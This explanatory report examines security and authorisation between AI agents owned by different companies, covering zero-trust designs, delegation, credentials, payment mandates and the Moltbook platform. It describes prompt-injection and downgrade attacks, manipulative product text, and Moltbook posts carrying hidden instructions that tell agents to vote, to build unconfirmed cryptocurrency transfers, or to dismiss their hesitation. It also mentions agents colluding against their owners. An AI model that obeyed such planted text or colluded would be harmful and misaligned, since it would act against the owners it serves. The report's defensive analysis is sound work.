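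The review rates this arrangement "none" on all seven of its requirements, which include attribution, revocation and tamper-resistant audit. It rates Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform on which one organisation runs its own agents, "substantial" on four of them. The comparison is harsh on the cross-company case, which the reviewers constructed because they found no documented example. Two companies with a long-standing supply contract would probably have agreed on at least some of these requirements.

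### The case that each company can guard its own resources

One view is that companies should handle these gaps through contracts, and that security requires only that each company protect its own systems. Nguyen and Husain (2026) built and tested a design based on this principle in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Two organisations exchange the public keys of the authorities that certify their agents, and share nothing else. The organisation receiving a request checks who sent it, confirms that its own agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions, and applies its own rules to every read or write. It also keeps its own log and can cut off a compromised partner.

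All these checks run in ordinary code outside the language model. In one test, an agent from one organisation asked another organisation's agent to mark a student as graduated. The second agent saved the change when the checks were absent, but when they were present the code blocked it, because the design lets outside organisations read records but not write to them.

Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack on agents using five different models. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% with no defence to 84% with all the blocking checks. On the eleven attacks they measured at every stage, it rose from 40% to 80%. The checks stopped 71% of unauthorised requests to change another organisation's records, up from 16% before the access rules were added. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks added less than a thousandth of a second per request.

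The results were much worse where the caller had permission to ask. The system stopped 52% of prompt injections, almost the same as with no defence. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) explains why: zero trust establishes who is asking and in what context, but hostile input can hijack an agent that has authenticated correctly. This problem exists inside one company too, so it is a reason not to rely on zero trust alone, but not a reason to avoid using it between companies. The models tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so the 52% is weak evidence of how well current models resist injection.

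The simulation ran all the organisations in one process, which is a more serious limitation for this question. A single monitor had access to every call and the origin of each request, and all the organisations wrote to one log. Two real companies lack this complete view. Nguyen and Husain expect a real deployment to carry the missing information in signed tokens, but they did not test how well that works.

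Their rule that outsiders may read but not write also suits a student record better than a negotiation. The retailer's forecast is valuable because the tent maker can read it.

### The case that the old assumptions fail

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, take the opposite position, arguing that current defences assume a unified system of trust, which disappears when agents belong to different organisations. An agent that is harmless by itself may leak secrets or break its owner's policy when an outsider's agent sends it messages. They urge the field to pause large-scale deployment until it has defences against all seven challenges.

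Their paper presents arguments and hypothetical attacks, not experiments. Several of the attacks could also happen inside one firm, as the table shows.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Does it occur inside one firm? | What divided ownership adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted grouping | An unknown agent or model joins a team at short notice | Yes, for example through a backdoored model from a public repository | Nobody can vet every member |
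| Collusion | Agents secretly coordinate against their owners' wishes | Yes | No owner can see both ends of the conversation |
| Conflicting incentives | Each agent favours its own principal | Rarely, since one owner can set a common objective | The conflict itself |
| Drift in shared learning | Agents that learn from each other adopt a distorted goal | Yes, if the firm's agents retrain each other | Each owner sees only part of the drift |
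| Lost provenance | Nobody can trace which input caused an action | Yes, because a model blends its inputs | Separate logs break the trail |
| Context bypass | Harmless answers from several agents combine to reveal a secret | Yes | No company sees all the questions if the agents have different owners |
| Confidentiality and integrity | Agents that process encrypted data cannot vouch for the result | Rarely, since one operator can usually see and sign its output | The parties hide data from each other |

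Only conflicting incentives and the last challenge arise mainly from divided ownership. Ko and colleagues illustrate the last one with a patient who sends encrypted scans to several vendors' agents and gets back an encrypted prescription. The patient decrypts it, changes the dose and takes it to a pharmacy. The vendors never saw the readable version, so they cannot show that the patient altered it.

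Their example of context bypass, by contrast, involves two agents with the same owner. A contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Neither answer alone breaks the rule against revealing an individual's salary, but together they do. The company could keep a single record of everything the contractor has asked, though existing tools would not help much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found no mechanism, even within one organisation, that limits the total information an agent gathers to what its task requires. Nguyen and Husain had the same difficulty when one request read private data from two offices. The request looked identical to legitimate work, so their system flagged it for review instead of blocking it.

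The remedies for unvetted grouping, collusion and lost provenance are mostly unavailable when no single firm owns the whole system. A firm that owns everything can approve every model, log every message and search those logs after a failure, but to do the same, two firms would have to share information that their lawyers may not let them release.

The two positions are largely about different goals. Nguyen and Husain show that a company can do a lot to protect its own systems without a common owner. Ko and colleagues ask whether the whole interaction turns out as its participants intended, which a company cannot ensure by guarding its own database. The retailer needs its access rules in either case, so it is too strong to conclude that existing security fails.

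To settle conflicts between agents, Ko and colleagues suggest a controller model that monitors the agents and proposes a resolution for people from both organisations to approve. The controller would fall far short of a common owner, but both companies would still have to trust it and share information with it. In a dispute over price, it might need access to both the retailer's $94 limit and the tent maker's $86 floor.

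### Passing on news of a compromise

Permissions can also become unsafe after a company grants them. Suppose the retailer lets the tent maker's agent read the forecast and enter delivery dates in the retailer's planning system, and the tent maker's agent passes both permissions to the fabric mill's agent. An attacker then takes over the tent maker's agent. The mill's credentials are still valid, so a decision point that examines only the mill would keep accepting its requests.

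Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, designed a way for the decision point to take the whole delegation chain into account. They separate the authority that an agent received (D) from the authority that it can use at a given moment (E). The second is the overlap of three sets:

E = D ∩ C ∩ K

C contains the operations that the current security mode of this branch of work allows. K contains those that policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it in the chain. Because E is always a subset of D, a change in the security mode or in a reported condition can reduce or restore an agent's authority but never extend it beyond the original grant.

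In the example, a monitoring system would report the takeover, and the retailer's decision point would check the report's source and age. The policy might then let the mill's agent keep reading the forecast but stop it from changing delivery dates. If the mill's agent reads a malicious document, the decision point also reassesses any actions by the tent maker, further up the chain, that depend on the mill's work. It can put that branch into a "jail" mode that permits only a few safe operations, while the tent maker's unrelated work continues.

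Khan and Syed worked through six cases by hand but did not run a test, so Agent-ZTA has no measured results. For instance, when an agent higher in the chain is degraded, the last agent keeps read access but loses write access. When a required report is missing or out of date, the decision point refuses the write. When the degraded agent is outside the chain, nothing changes. The cases show what the rules imply, but not whether the rules would stop real attacks or how much legitimate work they would interrupt. The design also cannot undo a completed action, so the mill keeps a forecast it has already read.

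Khan and Syed assume that something else detects the compromise and reports it, and that the decision points and delegation records are trustworthy. One company can arrange all of this for its own agents. When several companies are involved, the first to learn of a compromise is often the one with the most to lose from announcing it. The tent maker might lose orders to a competitor or face claims from its customers. The retailer could warn others if it noticed strange messages from the sales agent, but a mistaken warning would harm the tent maker. A rival might also send a false warning, and checking who sent it would not establish whether it was true.

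Missing reports are also a problem. By default, Agent-ZTA blocks an operation when a required report is missing, which is sensible inside one company. Between companies, any participant that stopped sending reports, whether deliberately or because its server had failed, could halt the others' work. Companies would be tempted to relax the rule to keep goods moving.

The technology for sending such news already exists. The OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved a final standard for delivering security events between connected systems in real time, and two more that cover changes to login sessions and accounts. Companies first tested products against the final versions that October, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). The standards let a company send a warning in a form that others can process, but they don't give the company a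 reason to send it.

Rivals are therefore most likely to hear such news when a contract requires a supplier to report it, or when an intermediary can detect the problem itself. A platform like Keelvar could suspend a bidder's agent without waiting for the bidder to report the problem. A retailer that found the tent maker through its Agent Card would have neither a contract nor a platform.

### When agents choose their own protocol

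Before any of these checks can run, the two agents need a common way to communicate. A2A gives the caller a fixed list of interfaces. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), intended for agents with no previous relationship, instead lets them negotiate the protocol in natural language. This helps them work together, but it also lets one agent persuade the other to use a weaker protocol.

Cryptographers call this a downgrade. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) defines it as a connection in which an honest party ends up with weaker protection than the best option both parties support. In that paper, an attacker between the two parties tampers with their messages. Wibowo and Polyzos describe a version for agents in which the counterparty itself asks for the weaker option.

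Suppose the retailer's agent asks for quotes in a signed, structured format. The tent maker's agent replies that its system has trouble with the format and suggests plain text. The retailer's agent has instructions to buy 100 tents and no rule about which formats it may accept, so agreeing looks like the helpful choice. If it agrees, it loses the fixed fields that would make a missing delivery date obvious, and it gives the tent maker more room to include manipulative text. If the signature also causes trouble, the agent may drop that too. This can happen without bad faith, since the tent maker's software may really be too old to handle the format.

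In an experiment in *Nothing Breaks* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.1 readily accepted such an excuse. It received a document which said that a newer, quantum-resistant method of exchanging encryption keys was causing failures with older clients, and which recommended a conventional setting until someone fixed the problem. The document didn't mention security or tell the agent to ignore its instructions. With no defence in place, the agent chose the weaker setting in all 40 runs. The experiment tested advice in a document rather than a negotiation with another agent, and newer models may be more careful, but the tent maker's agent could make the same argument in a message.

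A company can prevent this by setting its own minimum. *Fast and Secure Simultaneous Authentication of Equals for WPA3* (2026) proposes a Wi-Fi login in which the access point chooses how much computation each password guess requires. A rogue access point could choose a low figure to make guessing easier, so the connecting device refuses anything below its own threshold. The retailer's enforcement point could similarly reject any quote that lacks a signature or a required field, whatever the retailer's agent has agreed to. The rule has to be enforced outside the language model, because the other side can try to persuade the model to drop it.

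Wibowo and Polyzos report that such minimums remain unexplored for agents that negotiate protocols by themselves. The retailer would also lose some deals by setting a minimum. If the tent maker really can send only plain text, the two agents have no acceptable protocol in common, and somebody at the retailer has to decide whether the tents are worth an exception.

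## How can one company's agent verify what another's is authorised to do?

A company can reject any message that lacks a signature, but a valid signature shows only that the sender had the right key. Suppose the retailer wants 200 more tents for the spring, and its procurement agent accepts the tent maker's price. Before the tent maker sets the stock aside, it needs to know:

- which agent sent the acceptance
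- for whom that agent acts
- what the agent may commit its principal to
- whether that authority is still valid

The retailer needs to know the same about the sales agent. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an agent may correctly identify its user and still go beyond what the user asked it to do.

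### What each method proves

A signed Agent Card helps the retailer identify the sales agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent may agree to. Cards describe agents that receive messages, so the procurement agent, which starts the conversation, may not have one. The tent maker therefore needs another way to identify it.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took up in 2025, lets a website identify who runs an agent's software. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys online, its software signs each web request, and the receiving site checks the signature. If a retailer rents its agent from an AI provider, the signature may identify the provider instead of the retailer.

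Federated login is better at showing whom an agent acts for than what it is authorised to do. With federated login, the tent maker accepts a signed statement from the retailer's login system that a request comes from a particular employee. The statement identifies the employee but gives no authority to spend money.

OAuth, a standard for letting software use a service on someone's behalf, adds permissions. The software presents a token with each request, and the token's "scopes" list what the software may do. An extension called token exchange lets an agent swap a token from the retailer for one that the tent maker's ordering system accepts. The new token can name both the agent and the employee it acts for.

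Scopes tend to be broad. One of the review's examples is "email.send", which lets an agent send email but doesn't restrict the recipients or purpose. A scope for placing orders wouldn't specify the tents or the price. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds structured details such as an amount, but the two companies have to agree on what each field means.

A verifiable credential, which is a signed statement that an issuer makes about the holder of an identifier, can be more specific. The identifier is often a decentralised identifier (DID), which its owner controls with a cryptographic key, without relying on an account with any one provider. The retailer could give its agent a credential for orders of camping equipment up to $20,000. The agent would present the credential and prove that it held the matching key, and the tent maker could check both without connecting its login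 system to the retailer's.

All of these can go out of date. An issuer can make a credential expire within minutes, or publish a list of revoked credentials for the other company to check. A credential that expires at a set time may stay valid after the agent has finished its task, or expire halfway through.

| Method | Which agent? | For whom does it act? | What may it commit to? | Is that still valid? |
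|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | The agent that the publisher describes | The card names a publisher, which may not be the principal | Only the publisher's own claims about skills | The card does not show this |
| Federated login | It identifies a person or account, not an agent | Yes, between companies that have connected their login systems | No | Only for the login session |
| OAuth with token exchange | The token can name the agent | The token can name the person | Broad scopes, unless the companies agree on extra fields | Until the token expires or the issuer revokes it |
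| Verifiable credential | Yes, if the agent proves that it holds the key | Yes, if the issuer includes it | Yes, in as much detail as the issuer includes | Yes, if the verifier checks expiry and revocation |
| Short-lived credential of any type | Depends on the credential | Depends on the credential | Depends on the credential | Yes, to within the credential's lifetime |

The review concludes that no single type of credential is enough. The tent maker might need one credential to identify the software, another to show that the retailer delegated authority to it, and proof that the agent holds the right key. It would also need a record of each step by which authority passed to the agent.

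By August 2026 standards bodies had published many of the components, including OAuth 2.0, token exchange, DIDs and verifiable credentials, but no standard for combining them. AIMS, the broadest proposal for agents, was still an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing measures that other controls depend on.

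### Why federated login is a poor fit

When one of the tent maker's employees logs in to the retailer's supplier portal, both companies know roughly what to expect. The employee has had the same account for years, logs in each morning and does a job that changes slowly, and the two IT departments connected their systems beforehand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that agents break these assumptions because they create sub-agents on demand, gain new abilities during a session, and take actions whose chain of authority may cross four or five trust boundaries.

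Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *InterSAGE* that OAuth and OpenID Connect (the usual protocol for federated login) assume that a person is allowing an application to use a service. When two agents deal with each other, neither is a person and both need to prove who they are.

Suppose the retailer's agent asks a haulier's agent to collect the tents, and the haulier's agent passes the job to a subcontractor's agent, which asks the tent maker to release them. The tent maker may trust the haulier's login system but has never heard of the subcontractor. Even a valid login from the subcontractor would not show that the retailer had asked for the collection.

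Some tokens can carry restrictions along such a chain. With a macaroon, for example, each holder can add a condition, such as "200 tents only" or "before Friday", but cannot remove one that an earlier holder added. The tent maker still has to understand every condition. The review surveyed mechanisms that narrow authority at each step and found evidence for them only within a single organisation, if at all.

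MCP's July 2026 revision helps with a smaller part of the problem by letting an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when an operation needs them. But its rules cover only the connection between a client and a server, and don't pass on the chain of authority behind the request.

Federated login is still useful between companies that know each other. It already connects many organisations' human users across the web, although the review found evidence of agents using it only within a single organisation. The retailer could also keep one account with the tent maker and manage the individual agents itself. The tent maker would then know only that an order came from the retailer. That may be enough for a routine purchase, since the tent maker expects the retailer to pay no matter which agent placed the order. But if one agent misbehaves, the tent maker can't block it without blocking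 all the retailer's agents.

### Four problems that a better token would not solve

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies four open problems in extending trust across several organisations, none of which is mainly about token format.

One problem is deciding whose statements to trust. If the procurement agent presents a credential signed by the retailer's purchasing department, the tent maker has to establish that the signing key belongs to the retailer and that the department may authorise the agent to spend $20,000. Existing trading partners can exchange keys in advance, but companies that have never dealt with each other have no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials to rely on.

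Companies also need to agree on what a permission means, because two systems can read the same token correctly and still apply it differently. The retailer may use "approve purchase" to mean agreeing a price and quantity, while the tent maker's system treats it as also covering delivery terms and a repeat order next season.

Verification gets harder when the original instruction is in ordinary language, such as "restock the camping range". A language model could translate it into precise permissions, but the review points out that this is circular. The model would be writing the rules that govern it, so a manipulated prompt could lead it to widen its own authority. A person could approve the translation, but that would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

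Liability is another open problem. The companies must agree on whose evidence counts when a chain of agents causes harm, and how much of the chain each of them must record. The retailer's records might show that its agent had a $10,000 limit, while the tent maker's show a valid credential for $20,000. Both could be accurate, and the companies would have to rely on contract law to determine which limit applies.

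The last problem is how much of the chain to disclose. A full delegation chain could reveal the purchasing manager's name, the retailer's spending limit and the other companies involved. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might let the retailer prove that the chain is valid. According to the review, this will probably be difficult for long chains, because they have several issuers and contain conditions that can't be expressed as a range of numbers.

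A spending limit is an easier case, and the retailer can keep it private without advanced cryptography. Once the agents have agreed on $18,000, the retailer can issue a credential for that order alone. The tent maker learns that the retailer has authorised that price, but not what the retailer's limit is.

### InterSAGE's mutual attestation

InterSAGE is a proposed set of protocols that would run alongside MCP and A2A and let each agent check the other before they work together. Each agent gets an Agent Identity Card, which a registry signs:

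card = Sign(identifier, public key, maximum permissions)

Before signing, the registry checks who developed the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and where it operates. A thief who stole the operator's login could not pass off different code as the original, because the developer's signature and the code's fingerprint would not match.

A protected component called a kernel holds each agent's private key and signs on the agent's behalf. This means a prompt injection that takes over the model cannot copy the key. When the procurement agent contacts the sales agent, the exchange has six steps:

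1. The retailer's kernel looks up both cards in the registry and checks their signatures, expiry dates and revocation status.
2. It generates a random number, signs it with the procurement agent's key and sends the number and signature to the tent maker's kernel.
3. The tent maker's kernel checks the signature, then generates and signs a random number of its own and sends that back.
4. The retailer's kernel checks the reply.
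5. The kernels work out what the session may do.
6. Each kernel issues a session token that expires after a set time.

In step 5, the session's permissions S are the overlap of three sets:

S = P ∩ A ∩ B

Each agent's card sets the maximum permissions for that agent, and the responding agent's own policy sets what it allows the caller to do. A session gets only the permissions that both cards and the policy allow. A mistake in the policy can therefore block legitimate work, but it can't give the session more than both cards permit.

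This rule works better for agents that share a task than for agents on opposite sides of a sale. The procurement agent needs permission to place orders, and the sales agent needs permission to accept them. If neither agent has the other's permission, the overlap includes neither permission. The retailer and the tent maker would have to define a shared permission, such as "negotiate a tent order", and put it on both cards. The paper's examples of permissions are technical, such as reading files or making network requests, and don't include spending limits.

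Delegation, too, works only within one company. An agent can issue a more limited card to a sub-agent, and if the registry revokes the parent's card, the sub-agent's card stops working. But the sub-agent inherits the parent's "tenant", its organisation's area on the platform, and Zou and colleagues describe delegation between tenants as structurally impossible. So the retailer's agent could not use this method to pass authority to the haulier's agent.

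Zou and colleagues evaluate InterSAGE with arguments and report no experiments. They argue that an attacker would have to forge a signature to break the design, assuming that the registry is honest, the kernels are intact and the cryptography is sound. InterSAGE also scores best in their comparison with seven other designs on 13 features, but they chose the features to match their own design. They leave formal proofs, speed tests and simulated attacks to later papers.

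The published steps show why those tests matter. In a standard challenge and response, each side signs a number the other side has just chosen, which proves the signature is new. In InterSAGE's description, each kernel signs a number it chose itself, and the signature doesn't name the intended recipient. The tent maker could therefore forward the retailer's signed number to another company, which might accept it as coming from the retailer. The kernels also derive a shared secret from the two numbers and two signatures, all of which cross the network, so anyone who could read the exchange could also calculate the secret.

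Encrypting the connection would hide the values from outsiders, and having each side sign both numbers and both names would prevent the forwarding. These are small corrections to an early design, but until someone makes and tests them, InterSAGE is better evidence of what a complete system would need than of how to build one.

### A spending limit that changes during a negotiation

An agent can pass every identity check and still act on authority it no longer has. Suppose that at 9:00 the retailer gives its procurement agent a credential for orders up to $20,000, valid until 17:00. The agent checks the limit and starts negotiating with the tent maker. At 11:00 the finance manager cuts the limit to $10,000. At 11:30 the agent agrees to buy 200 tents at $90 each, for a total of $18,000, which is $8,000 over the new limit.

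| Check | Who carries it out | Result at 11:30 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compares the price with the limit it read at 9:00 | Buyer | Allows the order |
| The buyer's policy decision point reads the current limit before the acceptance leaves | Buyer | Blocks the order |
| The seller checks the signature and expiry of the all-day credential | Seller | Allows the order |
| The seller checks a credential that the buyer renews every 15 minutes | Both | Blocks the order, because the 11:15 credential covers only $10,000 |
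| The seller asks the buyer whether the 9:00 credential is still valid | Both | Blocks the order if the buyer revoked the credential when it cut the limit |
| The buyer's finance system checks the limit before paying | Buyer | Blocks the payment, but the agent has already accepted |

The retailer's check before acceptance is the most reliable because it needs nothing from the tent maker. The retailer's own software has to run it, outside the language model, each time the agent tries to make a commitment. The check also has to cover every way the agent can accept. If it examines only formal A2A messages, an agent that can also send email could bypass it by writing "agreed".

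The 9:00 credential has a genuine signature and has not expired, so the tent maker can learn of the new limit only from the retailer. The retailer could send the change using the security event standards that the OpenID Foundation has approved, if both companies had connected their systems to use them. InterSAGE's published steps check for revocation when a session opens, so a session that began at 9:00 could also miss the change until its token expired.

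Short-lived credentials reduce the delay without removing it. With a 15-minute credential, the agent could still exceed the new limit for up to 15 minutes after the cut. A one-minute credential would shorten that to one minute, but the retailer would have to issue 480 of them in an eight-hour day instead of 32. Computers can easily handle that number, and the bigger problem is that a brief failure of the issuing system would interrupt every negotiation.

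*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends fresh checks at important points, since a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. It also warns against asking people to reapprove too often, because they stop reading the requests or grant permanent permission to stop them. Software can reread a limit without asking anyone, so the retailer can reserve human approval for orders that are unusual or above a certain size.

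An agent can exceed even an up-to-date limit if it negotiates with several suppliers at once. Suppose the retailer's total budget for tents is $10,000. Two suppliers could each accept a $9,000 order at the same moment, and each order would pass a check against the full amount. The decision point has to reserve $9,000 when it approves the first order, so that only $1,000 remains when it checks the second. The suppliers can't do this because neither knows about the other's order.

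### How a payment mandate works

Payments are the most developed case, because the companies involved have had to decide which party checks what. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses mandates that a person signs and other parties check. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a buyer can approve a specific purchase directly or set conditions and let an agent complete the purchase later. For the tents, the second option would work like this:

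1. The procurement agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable tents, the quantity and the permitted merchants. The payment mandate sets the maximum amount, the permitted payees and the payment method.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not rely on a language model, shows both to the purchasing manager. The manager approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
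3. The manager leaves. The agent puts together an order with the tent maker, which signs a checkout listing the tents and the final price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the items or the price.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the retailer's payment credentials, checks the payment mandates against the manager's conditions and issues a payment token.
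6. The tent maker compares the checkout mandates with the checkout it signed and with the permitted items and merchants. It then asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The tent maker and the processor then return signed receipts.

The mandates address all four questions. The key in the open mandate identifies the agent, the signature shows who authorised it, the conditions limit what it may buy, and the expiry date sets when that permission ends. Either the manager or the company that provides the agent may sign the open mandates. If the provider signs, the other parties are relying on it to have obtained the manager's approval.

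The tent maker's signature on the checkout, in turn, gives the retailer assurance that the company stands behind the price, so the retailer doesn't have to investigate how much authority the sales agent has. The signature would be valid even if the sales agent had offered tents at $9 by mistake and the tent maker's system had signed the checkout.

AP2 also limits what each party sees. The manager's price ceiling is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider and the payment processor, while the tent maker receives the checkout mandate. The agent presents the mandates only after the tent maker has signed a price, so the ceiling cannot affect that negotiation. But AP2 lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and a tent maker that did so might learn the ceiling before negotiating the next order.

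An outdated limit would still be a problem. If the manager signed an open payment mandate for up to $20,000 and finance then cut the limit, an $18,000 order would still meet the mandate's conditions. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The retailer could also ask its credential provider to enforce the lower limit, since the provider must issue a token before the payment can go ahead.

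AP2 lets a mandate set a total budget across several purchases, and whoever checks the mandate then has to keep track of earlier purchases. For single purchases, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until the merchant or credential provider has rejected the previous one. That rule depends partly on the agent obeying it, and AP2 classes shopping agents as potential attackers. It would be safer for the credential provider to keep its own count.

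A mandate can also be genuine without reflecting what the buyer wanted. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The protocol protects a signed mandate, but not the product descriptions, tool results and messages that shaped the agent's choice beforehand.

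Suppose the retailer's mandate permits two models of tent at up to $20,000 in total. A manipulative product description could steer the agent to the more expensive model, and the order would still pass every signature and amount check. The manager could prevent this by naming one model and a lower ceiling, but that would leave the agent less to decide.

### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks started with the more basic problem of helping a shop tell a legitimate shopping agent from a malicious bot. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, the agent's software signs its web requests using a method based on Web Bot Auth and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. The shop, or a security company that protects its website, looks up the agent's public key and checks the signature.

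Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and issues tokens that stand in for the card number. Each token is tied to a particular agent and to the cardholder's permission, so a thief who copied one could not easily use it elsewhere.

| | AP2 | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs or issues the proof? | The buyer or the agent's provider signs the open mandates, the agent signs the closed ones, and the merchant signs the checkout | The agent's software signs its requests | Mastercard issues a token for a registered agent |
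| Who checks it? | The merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor | The merchant or its security provider | Mastercard and the companies that process the payment |
| What does it mainly prove? | That the purchase meets conditions the buyer approved | That a recognised agent sent the request | That this agent may use this card |
| Who bears a loss? | AP2 supplies evidence but does not decide | Card dispute rules and the law decide | Card dispute rules and the law decide |

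A merchant could use the schemes together, checking Visa's signature to decide whether to let an agent into its shop and an AP2 mandate to decide whether to accept the order. The merchant may recognise an agent that has no authority to buy 200 tents, or receive a valid mandate from an agent it doesn't know.

The signatures don't settle who pays for a mistake. In a dispute over a card payment, the network's rules and the law determine whether the cardholder, the card issuer or the merchant bears the loss. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how to check that the mandates and receipts match, so that they can serve as evidence of what each party saw. It leaves others to define the dispute process and decide how long to keep the evidence.

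These efforts are starting to converge. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that on 28 April the FIDO Alliance announced plans for common standards. The Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another on how agents authenticate. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes Verifiable Intent as an auditable record of what an agent was told to do and when.

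A common standard is more likely because the two largest Western card networks belong to the same group, but companies cannot yet rely on one. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system in 2026 because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine.

### What payment schemes leave out

A mandate can cover an order without covering everything the agents negotiated. The tent maker's signed checkout can include delivery and return policies, and the hash would reveal any later change to them. But AP2's standard conditions for a checkout deal with the items and the merchants, so the purchasing manager can't use them to require delivery by 1 May or to forbid a clause that renews the order automatically. Companies can define extra conditions, as long as whoever checks the mandate has software that can process them.

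Some ordinary purchasing decisions don't fit AP2's rules either. The quantity in an order must match the mandate exactly, and the agent cannot split one open checkout mandate across several orders. A retailer that authorised the purchase of 200 tents could not use that mandate to buy 120 from one supplier and 80 from another, even if that was the cheapest option. AP2 imposes this restriction to prevent duplicate orders.

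AP2 also does not currently cover one shopping agent delegating to another, so the procurement agent could not hand part of its mandate to the haulier's agent to pay for transport. The retailer would need to issue a separate mandate or let its own agent make the payment.

Neither side can benefit from mandates unless both support them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping protocol that works with AP2. Its *AP2 Mandates* explains that the feature becomes active only if the business and the buyer's platform both declare support. A retailer that wants the protection should therefore require a mandate at its enforcement point.

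Businesses often buy from each other without using a card. The retailer may pay the tent maker by bank transfer 30 days after receiving an invoice, under a supply contract signed years earlier. AP2 began with cards, and support for real-time bank transfers is planned, but an invoice arrangement may have no credential provider or card network to check the agent's authority. The companies would then have to check it themselves.

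Other dealings involve no payment. When the sales agent asks for next season's forecast, a payment mandate has no fields to specify whether the tent maker may receive the data or how it may use them. The retailer could issue a verifiable credential that permits the tent maker to use the forecast to plan production but not to set prices, though it would still have to trust the tent maker to comply.

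## What has happened when agents with different owners met?

Credentials and mandates let a company check that another company's agent has the authority to make a deal, but not whether its messages are safe for a language model to read or whether the deal is any good. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, some accounts posted text designed to hijack other people's agents. In experiments on bargaining, selling and pricing, agents caused losses without attacking anybody, because their principals' interests conflicted.

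### Hostile messages on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a site where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It was built around OpenClaw, software for running a personal assistant agent. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* explains that such agents often have broad access to their owners' files and tools, and fetch new content and act on it at regular intervals. Agents with thousands of different owners were therefore reading text from strangers all day, with almost no moderation.

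*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first 72 hours. Of the posts, 506 (2.6%) had embedded instructions aimed at the agents reading them. The most prolific account posted 60 times, nearly always with the same hidden text, which asked agents to vote for the post and follow another account. A second account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained ready-made commands, and it told agents that any hesitation they felt was only the result of their training.

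These figures count attempts. Riegler and Gautam call the techniques effective, but their data cover what accounts posted, not which agents obeyed. Riegler later said, in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, that the worst accounts had instructions to behave this way. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people will use agents to attack strangers' agents when they get the chance, but poor evidence that agents start such attacks by themselves.

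Other counts are higher because they measure different things. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act. It matched posts against a list of phrases, which would also pick up harmless advice on setting up a tool. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) found injections in 10.07% of 137,014 items. It gives a rate of 18.85% for an earlier, smaller sample, but the counts reported for that sample, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, work out to about 9%. A few busy accounts can also change the rate a lot, so a company can't use any of these percentages to predict how often its own agent will face an attack.

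Moltbook also did little to verify who its users were. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and describes the contents in *Hacking Moltbook*. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more with a simple script, and the site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was a language model or a person posting by hand. A thousand votes on a post might have come from a dozen people's agents. Someone could inflate a supplier's position in the same way in any market that ranked suppliers by other agents' recommendations.

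The open database also held the login tokens of every registered agent, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. Outsiders could also edit existing posts. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook had closed the last gap by the next day. But Riegler and Gautam had collected their posts while the database was still open, so nobody can be sure that each post came from the account named on it. Private messages were just as exposed, and in some of them agents had sent each other passwords for unrelated services.

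Zenity Labs followed one account's attempt to steal cryptocurrency. The account published an emotional story to attract other agents' attention, and its other posts contained instructions for building a tool that would send cryptocurrency without asking the owner to confirm. Zenity Labs could not verify that any agent had paid. Several agents recognised the trap, explained in the comments how it worked, and warned others.

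Those warnings are among the better things anyone has seen agents do for strangers. But the warnings also come from strangers, and an attacker can write a false one. When Ko and colleagues listed the dangers of agents with different owners in 2025, they had to rely on hypothetical attacks. A few months later, hundreds of real attempts appeared on Moltbook, but there is hardly any information about how many worked.

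### Controlled tests of manipulation

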